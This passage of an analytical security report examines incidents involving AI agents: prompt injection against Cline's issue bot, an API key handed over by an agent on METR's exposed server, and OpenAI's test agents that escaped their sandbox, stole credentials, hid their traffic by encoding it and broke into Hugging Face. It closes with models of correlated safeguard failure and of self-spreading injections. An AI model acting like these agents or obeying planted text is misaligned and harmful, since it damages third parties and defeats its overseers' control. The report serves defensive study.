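The flaw is well documented, the theft less so. Khan demonstrated the first step on his copy of the repository, using his own key for the model, and the agent ran the planted command in every attempt. He inferred the later steps from the settings of Cline's jobs. Rizwan accepts the whole route, from the issue title through the cache to the publishing tokens, but describes it as something an attacker could do. All he writes about 17 February is that a third party used the token that was still active.

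Khan had been checking Cline's public build records since his report, in case somebody tried the attack. Between 31 January and 3 February he found unusual failures in the nightly jobs, of a kind that a cache-tampering tool he had published tends to cause. He thought somebody had successfully tampered with the cache. He called the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in, but said it was unclear whether the intruder had used it. After the bad release, he wrote that its publisher was "presumably" the person who had exploited the flaw.

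Bargury used Raptor, an investigation tool built on a coding agent, to search a public archive of GitHub activity, and recovered the deleted issue of 28 January. An account with a name resembling GitHub's own automation had opened it at 03:51 UTC and closed it about five minutes later, changing the title to "user error". More test issues followed until 31 January. In his first post, *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline’s Supply-Chain Compromise*, Bargury calls this issue the confirmed entry point. In his fuller report, he concludes with high confidence that the account's owner, whom he could not identify, stole the credentials and published the package. He suspects the owner is a bug-bounty hunter (someone who looks for flaws in return for rewards), partly because the same account had just tested a repository that the software company New Relic had set up for bug-bounty hunters.

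Bargury's archive evidence is good for the dates and the attempt, but weaker for the result, because the program that the planted text led to had been deleted and he could not recover it. None of these reports includes a record of the token leaving the nightly job, or anything that directly links the account behind the issue to the release three weeks later.

Later write-ups often drop this uncertainty. The Hacker News sets out Khan's chain and states that this is exactly what happened. Snyk writes that an unknown actor exploited the same flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure. That can't be literally right, because Cline had removed the agent by then and only a token taken earlier could still have worked. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* is more careful, noting that nobody has publicly confirmed the exact method, as is the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, which says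 the actor "reportedly" used the injection.

Prompt injection is still by far the most likely explanation. The attempt, the odd failures, the anonymous email and the bad release happened in the order it would predict, and the nightly job held the stolen token. But the remaining doubt affects which controls can be said to have been capable of stopping the release. If the thief got the token some other way, such as from a developer's laptop, removing the shell or the shared cache would have changed nothing. Revoking the right token on 9 February, or blocking long-lived tokens on npm, would have stopped the release however the token was stolen.

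### METR's open server, March 2026

According to METR (2026), one of its researchers was running agents on a personal server rented from Amazon. The researcher had deliberately made the server reachable from the internet, with a Google sign-in to keep strangers out. The server held an API key to METR's account for publicly available models. The compromise involved no planted documents and no second job to break into.

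The key should not have been on a personal server, where METR's central sign-in, isolated networks and monitoring offered it less protection. Afterwards METR clarified and extended its rules on putting its credentials on outside machines, and introduced a security review for any application that a researcher opens to the public. A review before launch might have caught both the key and the bug that exposed it. A firm rule against keeping METR's keys on personal machines would have been enough to protect the key, whatever else was wrong with the server.

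The sign-in was the next control to fail. The application was "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI model wrote most of it from loose instructions, and it contained a fault that silently turned authentication off. Engineers call this failing open, because the broken check lets everyone through. If the check had failed closed, blocking everyone, it would have kept the stranger out, and the researcher would have noticed at once because they would have been locked out too. Instead the application kept working normally for the researcher and stayed open to the whole internet for several days.

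METR suspects that the attacker found the site through certificate transparency lists, the public registers of the certificates that websites use for encryption. New sites appear in these lists soon after they are set up, so leaving the address unannounced did not protect it, even for a few days. A site name that mentions agents or language models also suggests that there may be a model key behind it.

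The attacker then asked an agent on the server for its API key and got it. This was direct prompt injection, but it hardly needed any trickery because, with the sign-in gone, the agent couldn't tell a stranger's request from the researcher's. A model that refused to reveal keys might have slowed the attacker down, but probably not for long. The attacker also added their own login key to the server to keep access even if the sign-in was restored, and anyone able to do that could very likely have found the API key without the model's help.

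### Three weeks without an alarm

The attacker used the stolen key for three weeks and consumed credits worth about $600,000, an average of nearly $29,000 a day. METR gives three reasons why it didn't notice.

METR's staff were used to heavy usage because large evaluations consume huge numbers of tokens. They had also learned to disregard odd errors, including false warnings that METR had reached its usage limit, because tests of unreleased models produce so many of them. Not all users could see on the internal dashboard when the model provider was rejecting requests for exceeding a limit, so many people who might have questioned the rejections didn't know about them. The provider had given METR the credits for free, so no bill arrived and no budget ran out. At the time, there was also no way to set a spending limit on this type of key.

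Each of these problems would have been easier to overcome alone. A dashboard showing everybody the rejected requests might not have helped much while staff dismissed such errors as noise. A bill would probably have alerted staff even with the existing dashboard, because somebody has to approve a payment. An alert for departures from the key's normal daily use looks like the best single change available to METR at this stage. It would not have prevented the theft, but it could have led staff to end the misuse within a day or so, provided evaluations did not trigger it so often that they ignored it too.

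ITPro's headline *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* overstates the loss, since METR received no bill. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* explains that the figure is the commercial value of the credits. The provider bore whatever it cost to run the models. METR does not report what the thief used the models for.

Once METR realised that the extra usage did not belong to any evaluation, it traced the usage to the researcher's server and cut off everything the server could have exposed. It revoked all of the researcher's access, stopped the server and kept a copy for investigators, replaced every credential on it, and copied and wiped the researcher's laptop. It also told the AI company that had supplied the credits. Replacing one key would not have been enough, because the attacker could still log in to the server,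 where a new key would have been as exposed as the old one.

METR's security consultant, Calif, confirmed the findings and made its own assessment. Neither METR nor Calif found any compromise beyond the single key, partly because METR keeps keys for unreleased models, and for models without their usual safeguards, behind separate barriers, and this researcher had no access to them. The same mistake by a colleague with wider access could have been far more serious.

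METR has since added spending alerts to keys where the provider allows them and begun monitoring for unusual key use. It logs more database queries and API calls, has reduced false alerts, and has given its credentials shorter lifetimes and narrower scopes. It has also hired a head of security. METR reported these measures itself, as of 30 July 2026, and did not say how well they have worked.

Some of them also respond to a second episode. In early May, after a tip-off, METR saw attackers using agents to probe its public systems, possibly seeking access to advanced models. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query a database through its public transcript viewer, including some sensitive model outputs that should not have been stored there. An independent researcher reported the flaw, and METR took the service offline and paid a reward, an outcome Cline could also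 have had in January.

METR's first clean-up was incomplete. It shut down the faulty service while responding to the tip-off, but restarted it a few days later without having noticed the bug. The attackers had queried the service in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the flaw. METR now runs its public applications in an environment separate from its internal systems, so a similar mistake should no longer expose internal data.

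### The two cases compared

Actual harm was limited in both cases. The thief used METR's key as heavily as possible, but it gave access to little beyond public models. METR could reasonably attribute some of its luck to how it had divided its credentials. Cline's token gave access to the machines of everyone who installed the next release, and harm was limited because the thief chose to do almost nothing with it.

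Cline's exposure may also have lasted nearly as long as METR's three weeks. If the thief took the token between the issue of 28 January and the last of the odd failures on 3 February, they had it for 14 to 20 days before Cline revoked it. The eight hours usually quoted for Cline measure only how long the altered package was available.

| | Cline | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Probably text planted in the title of a public issue, which an agent with a shell read | A sign-in check that failed open, after which the attacker asked the agent for the key |
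| Secret | A long-lived npm token that could publish real releases | An API key for publicly available models |
| Hidden signal | The live token was missing from the page that Cline used to check its deletion | Heavy use and error messages looked like ordinary evaluations, and no bill arrived |
| Exposure time | Probably 14 to 20 days for the token, and about eight hours for the altered package | Several days for the open server, and three weeks of use for the key |
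| Harm | About 4,000 downloads of a package that installed an unwanted but legitimate program | Free credits worth about $600,000, with no sign of access to sensitive data |
| Remedy | No issue-sorting agent, no cache in release jobs, no long-lived npm tokens, and a test of each revoked credential | Rules for keys on outside machines, a review of public applications, and alerts on spending and unusual key use |

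## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. The chain of failures was similar to those at Cline and METR, except that those two cases involved outsiders who wanted something from the organizations. The agents started with tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. They then got Hugging Face's own credentials from a program that processes datasets and used them to gain administrator rights. OpenAI and Hugging Face both had warning signs and were slow to act on them.

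The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether an agent can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI explains in its technical report of 26 August that it had switched off the filters its products use to block dangerous cyber requests, to measure the most the models could do. Most of the activity came from an internal-only research model, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were not supposed to have open internet access, but they gained it through flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and harness of its coding product could cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of its level in the research set-up.

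Hugging Face concluded in a summary, reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), that the agents were trying to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disagreed after studying the agents' transcripts. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), they said the agents could already produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. In either case, no outsider had planted an instruction, so a filter for planted instructions would have found nothing.

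### From leaked tokens to administrator rights

On 10 July, one of the agents found their first Hugging Face credentials, 14 working user tokens, in a public dataset on Hugging Face itself and shared them with the others. The tokens let the agents upload files as ordinary users but did not give them access to the company's own servers.

Hugging Face processes uploaded datasets automatically, using programs called workers that run in its production systems and hold credentials for them. At 04:35 UTC on 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that pointed to files on the worker that would process it. Three minutes later, the worker opened those files and returned their contents, including credentials. The worker was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* explains that Hugging Face checked the locations of a dataset's files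 against a list of permitted addresses, but only when the files were remote.

Eleven and a half hours later, an agent used a second flaw to run its own commands on a worker. Hugging Face's later timeline and OpenAI's report show that the first flaw only returned files, although the company's first statement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), described both flaws as ways to run code. A control that stopped datasets from running code would therefore not have protected the credentials the company lost first.

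Once the agents could run commands on the workers, they could use one credential to get the next, much as a thief could with the chat tool's token. The workers could reach a cloud service that issues temporary credentials to the machine they run on, and Hugging Face blocked this route only after the incident. By the evening of 11 July, the agents also had a private key for the code repositories, a key to the company's private network (VPN) and a token for its messaging platform.

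At 22:43, according to noze, they gained administrator rights through a single stolen credential. Hugging Face ran its services on several clusters, groups of machines managed by Kubernetes software. A shared connector gave access to these clusters, and someone had mistakenly placed its account in the most powerful administrator group. Hugging Face and OpenAI seem to differ on how much access the stolen credential gave. According to noze's summary of the Hugging Face timeline, it gave full rights to several clusters. OpenAI reports that the agent used it to list about 54 destinations and had administrator-level but read-only access to one cluster.

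Narrow permissions did work where Hugging Face had them. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol had only one machine's temporary credentials, which let it read information about that machine. Kubernetes denied its request for the cluster's secrets.

Other stolen keys weakened the remaining defences. The agents obtained a key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens. They could use it to make new valid tokens, so revoking individual tokens would not have kept them out. They also used a stolen VPN key to connect an outside machine to the company's private network, where they could see 181 devices. Hugging Face protected its code repositories partly by restricting which networks could reach them, but the VPN key let the agents join a permitted network, and they downloaded four private repositories.

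noze argues that the wrongly configured connector was worth more at that moment than every previously unknown flaw in the chain. That is a fair description of the last step, although the agents could not have reached the connector without the flaws in the dataset workers. Hugging Face itself called the weaknesses familiar ones that a capable human attacker could have found, in extracts posted by skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

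### What the reported numbers count

The attack's scale is usually given as the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face reported over four and a half days, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. noze's daily counts put 4,914 of these on 9 and 10 July, before any worker had returned a credential, so at least 28% of the total came before the intrusion into Hugging Face's own systems. That intrusion lasted about two and a half days. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed. The true total may be higher than 17,600, because the figure covers only the actions Hugging Face could recover, mainly from logs on an outside machine the agents had used.

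Another common figure, that the agents ran code on 41 production servers, comes from OpenAI's report, which counts 41 "production dataset server workers". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* shortens this to servers, but a worker is a program, and one machine can run several. OpenAI confirms full control of at least one production machine, while noze describes a foothold spread over eleven.

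The damage to customers appears to have been small. Hugging Face found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a related benchmark, and some records of search queries. It found no changes to the models, datasets or software it publishes. The agents could have done more, because they had permission to write to the company's source code. OpenAI says that an agent modified a private repository, proposed a change and triggered an automated build, but that none of this reached a release. noze reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits or branches, which fits OpenAI's account only if the review describes what remained afterwards.

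The agents also stored some of what they stole in public places, including datasets on Hugging Face. HiddenLayer, a security company, later found Hugging Face's production configuration and credentials for several services in publicly accessible repositories. Any credentials that still worked remained exposed even after the agents were cut off.

### Hugging Face had signals but no urgent alert

The agents entered Hugging Face's systems on a Saturday, and about 44% of the recovered actions took place that day. Several of the company's security tools produced signals. According to noze, the tools rated the signals too low, and nothing combined them while the attack was running. TechTrenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* instead reports that the company's AI security system connected the signals but failed to alert the staff on call. Hugging Face also said in its first statement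 that its AI system connected them. In either account, the alert reached a person too late.

Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests its weekend monitoring had been inadequate.

The many failed actions also helped to hide the successful ones. SANS, a security-training organisation, notes that each early probe fell below the threshold for escalation. A rule that is applied to one event at a time is unlikely to catch an intruder that can make thousands of failed attempts that each look harmless.

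Hugging Face's security team cut off network access on 13 July. The last recovered action came about 58 hours after a worker first returned a credential. Neither the company's first statement nor noze's summary gives the time of the first signal from a security tool, so it isn't clear how much of that period came after it.

The investigation ran into a further monitoring gap because the agents had compressed and encoded their traffic, so investigators couldn't read it directly in the logs. A simple search found only a quarter of the secrets that Hugging Face later recovered by reproducing the encoding. Replacing only those would have left the other three-quarters in use. The company had first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but their safety filters rejected the attack data, so it ran GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on its own machines.

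### OpenAI's signals, from May to July

OpenAI had more time than Hugging Face, because its agents had been misusing the package service for weeks before they attacked another company.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI could see | What its staff did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw agents exchanging messages without permission and reaching the internet | OpenAI describes no response |
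| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the package service the night before | Responders found that agents had administrator access, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion by AI agents | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
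| 19 July | A monitoring tool reported unusual requests involving identities and permissions | Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored outside | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and discovered the connection |

The response failed on 27 June because people traced the tool's alert to the right evaluation but let the evaluation continue. The responders did much more on 5 July, but OpenAI says the incident leaders did not yet understand why the agents' messages to one another mattered. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

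OpenAI's report mentions no alert during the attack on Hugging Face itself. The next alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems in what the company treats as a separate chain of events. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud. Although the alert was useful, responders did not begin stopping the runs until 17:37, nearly three hours after this theft.

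Responders found credentials for Hugging Face among the files the agents had stored in an outside account. When they contacted the company on 20 July to have these replaced, they learned that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own intrusion. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the name of one of OpenAI's machines, which led OpenAI to realise that its agents were probably the intruder it had asked about three days earlier. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes as though Hugging Face had revoked all the credentials, but OpenAI's report confirms this for only two.

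The discovery came nine days after the first production credential leaked. Hugging Face had records of what the intruder did, but said in its first statement that it did not know which model was behind the intrusion. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, but had focused its monitoring of agents' written reasoning on internal coding work rather than research runs like these.

### The Australian Medicare portal

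Another case took OpenAI longer to discover and report. On 18 June 2026, one of its agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health-insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access and between 10 and 40 days after learning of it.

Better monitoring could have shortened the first part of the delay but not the second, which depended on how quickly people investigated and decided to report. With Hugging Face, OpenAI made the connection public within a day. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the Hugging Face intrusion the most severe activity of its kind that the company has found. A less severe case may seem less urgent to the company that caused it, but the owner of the affected system can't judge the urgency for itself until someone reports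 the case.

### Would the new monitor have been enough?

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of agents' written reasoning and actions. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Based on OpenAI's timeline, the alert would have come before 04:38 UTC on 10 July, at least five hours before an agent found the 14 user tokens. Staff could then probably have prevented the intrusion by stopping the runs promptly.

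This is OpenAI's own judgement of what its system would have done, and it doesn't publish the test behind it or the monitor's false alarm rate. OpenAI also knew what to look for. After the incident, it improved its ability to find this kind of behaviour in past transcripts, and a monitor tested on a known attack tends to look better than one tested on a new attack.

An earlier alert would also have needed a better response than the one on 27 June. Under the new rules, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports a later case, described by California's attorney general in a lawsuit filed on 16 November. The complaint alleges that on 20 September an agent escaped its sandbox during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. According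 to the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened. No court has tested these allegations.

### OpenAI's lesson about independent controls

OpenAI concludes that every security goal needs "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls" across prevention, detection and mitigation. Prevention should have kept the agents inside the test, detection should have revealed that they had left, and mitigation should have limited what they could do next. Several of OpenAI's controls were not fully independent because they shared dependencies.

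The package service allowed agents to install software without contacting the internet directly, so the barrier between the agents and the internet depended on a service they could attack. Many research workloads shared one credential for the service, and agents used that credential in June to obtain administrator rights. OpenAI removed it from new workloads in early July, but the agents then found other flaws in the service.

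Detection had a similar weakness, because the 956 secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. The break-in had therefore given the agents access to part of the system meant to detect it, though OpenAI doesn't report that they used the credentials to interfere with the tool.

The same service also made it possible to undo the clean-up. Earlier agents had left a stolen signing key, and the means to decrypt and use it, in a part of the service that anyone on it could read. On 19 July an agent running on another internal model found this material and made itself a new administrator credential. As with Cline's surviving token, an old compromise remained usable after staff had tried to repair it.

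OpenAI now plans two separate layers of network isolation for risky workloads, one around each sandbox and one around the whole cluster. It also plans controls to stop a compromised program from changing its own limits. The second layer will lower the odds of failure less if it shares weaknesses with the first.

More layers would not have changed the decision on 27 June, when people received the alert and chose to let the run continue. OpenAI's other plans address this more directly. It intends to define which behaviours require escalation, specify who has the authority to stop a run, and build tools that can end an evaluation when nobody answers an alert.

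### What remains unexplained

OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a quicker response, but it does not explain why on-call staff thought the June run could safely continue, or why the warning from May had so little effect. It says it is separately reviewing how it handles such incidents. Forlini notes that the report also omits the prompt given to the agents, any code, and the real messages they exchanged, some of which OpenAI had shown at the Black Hat conference. The prompt could help outsiders judge how clearly OpenAI had told the agents what was off limits.

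The outside investigation doesn't fill these gaps. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that three researchers from METR and Redwood worked at OpenAI for six days in total and took no payment for the assessment. OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, a period that covers the attack but not the missed warnings or the week in which OpenAI failed to recognise its own agents. METR has since called for independent experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants these experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data.

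ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, had already asked OpenAI in July to release the details for others in the industry to study. Schneier asks why the authorities have not charged OpenAI under the main US computer-crime law and compares the case to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped. The comparison has limits because OpenAI says its agents' actions were unintended, and intent may be hard to prove.

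The complaint in the California lawsuit also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 cases. It names Australian government websites among the systems involved. Losing control of an agent doesn't necessarily mean it broke into anything, so these figures are not counts of successful attacks. Without details of the unreported cases, outsiders can't tell how often OpenAI's other controls stopped an agent after the first one failed.

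## How linked failures change the odds

OpenAI's advice to use independent controls rests on arithmetic that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) spells out. If layers of defence fail independently, the chance that an attack gets past all of them is the product of each layer's chance of missing it. Three layers that each miss one attack in ten would together miss one in a thousand. If their failures are linked, the combined miss rate can be many times higher.

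### One permission and four steps

Suppose a stranger tries to steal a secret through the bug-report assistant and use it for a full day. Four things have to happen: the agent obeys the planted text (A), a secret is within its reach (B), a channel out of the company is open (C), and nobody notices the misuse for a day (D). The probability of the whole chain is

P(A, B, C and D) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A, B) × P(D | A, B, C).

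The vertical bar means "given that", so the last term is the chance that nobody notices given that the first three things have happened. The formula holds whether or not the failures are linked, but filling it with rates measured separately under other conditions is a mistake.

The numbers below are illustrative. In the second column, the company has given the assistant one overly broad permission, which lets it post anywhere under a developer's name. This permission gives an attacker more ways to send stolen data out and makes the theft look like the developer's ordinary work.

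| Step | Narrow permission | Over-broad permission |
|---|---|---|
| The agent obeys the planted text | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A secret is in reach | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| An outward channel is open | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Nobody notices for a day | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Whole chain | 0.006 | 0.036 |

The chain of failures is six times as likely with the broad permission, although the model is no easier to fool. A company that tested only how often the model obeys planted text would measure a 10% rate in both cases.

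Even accurate averages can understate the risk. If half the company's agents have the broad permission, the fleet-wide averages for the last two steps are 0.75 and 0.5, and multiplying the averages gives about 1.9% for the whole chain. The true average is 2.1%. The gap widens when the same agents are much more vulnerable at both steps. If both steps were certain in half the agents and had a 10% chance each in the other half, multiplying the averages would give a 30% chance of both happening, but the true figure would be about 50%.

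With the narrow permission, the chance of at least one complete theft over 100 independent exposures to planted text is 1 − (1 − 0.006)¹⁰⁰, or about 45%. With the broad permission, it is about 97%. Real exposures aren't independent, since the same text may reach many agents that run the same model with the same settings. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that shared prompts and common model versions can make failures cluster.

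If all 100 exposures were copies that succeeded or failed together, the chance of any theft would be 0.6% instead of 45%, but a success would mean 100 thefts. The average number of thefts is 0.6 either way. An attacker who rewrites the text after each failure raises the chance of a theft again, so the 45% and 97% are only rough guides.

### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers have long dealt with backups that fail along with the equipment they back up. Rausand and Lundteigen's university slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, divide the shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor. The root cause is the basic fault, and the coupling factor is whatever the components have in common that exposes them all to it, such as the same design, software, maintenance staff or procedures. If one model proposes commands and a similar model checks them, planted text can be the root cause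 and the models' similar training the coupling factor.

The beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, puts a number on the coupling. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures come from a cause that disables all of them, and that the remaining failures are independent. For two controls that each fail with probability p,

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)².

The first term is the chance of a shared failure, and the second is the chance that both controls fail separately.

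| β | Both fail, p = 10% | Both fail, p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.8% | 0.11% |
| 0.3 | 3.5% | 0.30% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 0.50% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

Even a small β greatly raises the odds of joint failure when the controls are good. At β = 0.1, joint failure is 1.8 times as likely as it would be if the controls failed independently when each control fails 10% of the time, and 11 times as likely when each fails 1% of the time. Better controls rarely fail together by coincidence, so nearly all the remaining risk of joint failure comes from the shared cause.

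A third control of the same kind adds very little protection. With p = 10% and β = 0.1, it lowers joint failure from 1.8% to about 1.1%, and more copies could never bring it below 1%. This is because the model assumes that a common cause always disables the whole group, as the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, points out in a handbook for its analysts. Nuclear plant operators have mostly moved to more detailed models for that reason. According to the handbook, the simple model is still useful where data on common causes are scarce, as they certainly are for AI safeguards.

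### How far AI safeguards fail together

Two papers from the second half of 2026 supply some of the missing data. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested controls that inspect an agent's action before it runs. The main test used 1,119 written examples of actions, 560 of which the controls should have blocked. Four language models and a rule layer of 174 fixed text patterns each checked every action.

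Two of the models, both made by Anthropic, each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions that needed blocking. If they had failed independently, both would have missed the same action in about 1.1% of cases, but they did so in 5.2%, or 29 cases. With these figures, the beta-factor formula gives a β of about 0.46. A checklist in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, which Rausand and Lundteigen describe, produces values between 0.005 and 0.1 for sensors, valves and control logic. The comparison is loose because worn equipment and misjudged commands are very different. Still, a company that checks one model with another should probably not assume a β as low as 0.1.

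Using models from two different companies didn't make their failures independent. Yang expresses each combination as the number of independent layers that would miss as much. A pair from OpenAI and DeepSeek was equivalent to between 1.3 and 1.4 layers, only slightly more than the 1.2 to 1.3 for two models from the same company.

A rule layer and a model missed far less together than either did alone. The rules missed 13.4% of cases and the model missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same case 1.4% of the time, and the measured figure was 1.3%. Yang found no link between their errors but notes that the data don't prove independence. On examples from another research team, where every control missed most of the dangerous actions, the errors of the rules and the models were only about halfway between independent and fully linked.

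A check that fails independently of the others can still miss a lot. The rules missed 53% of dangerous actions in a set about cloud services and similar systems, which they weren't written to cover. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule layer's miss rate fell by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three models had let through. A company that looked only at the rule layer's score would therefore have overestimated the benefit of the new rules.

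The results also depended on whether a request for human review counts as a catch. One model asked for review of 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, and five conclusions reversed depending on whether Yang counted those requests as catches or misses. A request should count as a catch only if somebody answers it and stops the action. In June, OpenAI's staff answered an alert but let the run continue.

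It isn't clear why the models fail on the same actions. They may share blind spots from similar training, or some actions may be hard for anyone to judge. Yang could attribute between 32% and 62% of the excess joint failures to difficulty, depending on how difficulty was measured, but could not determine what caused the rest. Programs written by people also fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers independently wrote versions of the same program, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. It also cites work by Nogueira and colleagues on programs written by 12 AI models, where a majority vote among five of the programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if they had failed independently.

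Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, studied seven safeguards against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to produce content it should refuse. Their formula for two safeguards doesn't require equal failure rates. If the rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between failures is ρ,

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Two safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, with a correlation of 0.4, fail together 4.6% of the time.

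Alotaibi and Ahmed measured safeguards one at a time, then combined the rates to estimate how many attacks would get through the whole stack. In every comparison precise enough to tell, more got through than estimated. The stack also refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with an estimate of 60%. These results come from jailbreak tests on two small open models released in 2023, so the figures don't transfer to agents. The correlations between safeguards were also no stronger than the correlation between two runs of the same attack with no safeguard. As in Yang's experiment, the difficulty of each case may explain much of the overlap.

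A second control still helps whenever it stops something the first lets through. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that several layers are better than one because no known technique is reliable enough alone. But the company has to measure the layers together to know how much protection it has.

### Loss and exposure time

The chain of four steps gives the chance of a theft but not its cost. A simple estimate of the yearly loss is

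L = N × (F + rT),

where N is the number of thefts a year, F is the damage done at once, r is the further loss per day and T is the exposure time in days. Better prevention lowers N, and faster detection lowers T.

Detection can be worth more than prevention when nearly all the harm builds up day by day. The thief in the METR case used about $29,000 of credits a day for three weeks. Stopping the theft after two days would have saved about 90% of the $600,000. To save as much on average, prevention would have to stop nine in ten such thefts. Detection is worth less when a thief does most of the damage immediately, for instance by copying a customer database. The table assumes one theft a year, a loss of $30,000 a day and an exposure time of 20 days.

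| Change | Yearly loss if F = 0 | Yearly loss if F = $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | $600,000 | $1,600,000 |
| Half as many thefts | $300,000 | $800,000 |
| Exposure cut to two days | $60,000 | $1,060,000 |

With these numbers, the two improvements save the same amount when the immediate damage is $480,000. In general, if prevention would stop a share a of thefts and detection would shorten the exposure from T to T′, detection saves more when r(T − T′) is greater than a(F + rT). The company also has to compare their costs.

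The over-broad permission in the earlier example raises the chance that a secret gets out from 3% to 4.5% per exposure. It also lowers the daily chance of noticing the misuse from 80% to 20%, so the misuse lasts an average of five days instead of 1.25. Thefts become one and a half times as common, and each lasts four times as long on average. These averages hold only if each day brings a new chance of detection. If the log never records the action, as in the earlier example of a silent log, checking it for another day doesn't make detection any more likely.

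Assuming a constant daily loss is also a simplification. The thief who took Cline's token probably held it for at least two weeks before publishing anything, so revoking it on any of those days would have prevented all the visible harm. The mass theft of credentials that Mandiant investigated took less than six hours. Against an attacker that fast, cutting exposure from 20 days to two prevents almost none of the loss, while cutting it to one hour might prevent most of it.

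The formula leaves out one advantage of detection. A preventive control usually covers one way of stealing a key, but an alert on unusual spending works however the thief got it.

### When planted text spreads

The thefts described so far were separate events. Some planted text also tells the agent to pass it on, so one successful injection can cause others. Epidemiologists describe this kind of spread with a reproduction number, R. For agents, R is the number of other agents that an infected agent reaches before somebody removes the text, multiplied by the chance that each of them passes it on.

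If R is below 1, the spread dies out by itself. One infected agent leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) total infections, including itself, which is two when R is 0.5 and ten when R is 0.9. If R is above 1, the number can keep growing until few uninfected agents remain. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) traces this kind of threshold to work on computer viruses by Kephart and White, who found that an infection persists only if machines make contact often enough compared with how fast people clean them. The fleet model described earlier, in which shared credentials let a poisoned component spread, has much the same threshold.

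In March 2026, Zhang, Wei and colleagues measured one of the two factors in R, the chance that a contact causes an infection (*AgentWorm*, 2026). They ran 2,250 trials of self-replicating instructions on a closed network of OpenClaw agents, the same agent that the altered Cline package installed. A trial counted as a success only if the instructions survived a restart, ran, and passed to another agent. The success rate was 40% for the most resistant of five models and 84% for the least resistant. They then assumed that each agent contacts five others per round, which gives 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 new infections per infected agent for the most resistant model and 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 for the least. They call these figures R, but they cover only one round, and an agent stays infected until somebody cleans it. With two contacts instead of five, an agent running the most resistant model would cause 0.8 new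 infections per round. By the paper's equations, that outbreak would fade only if owners cleaned more than about 44% of infected agents in each round.

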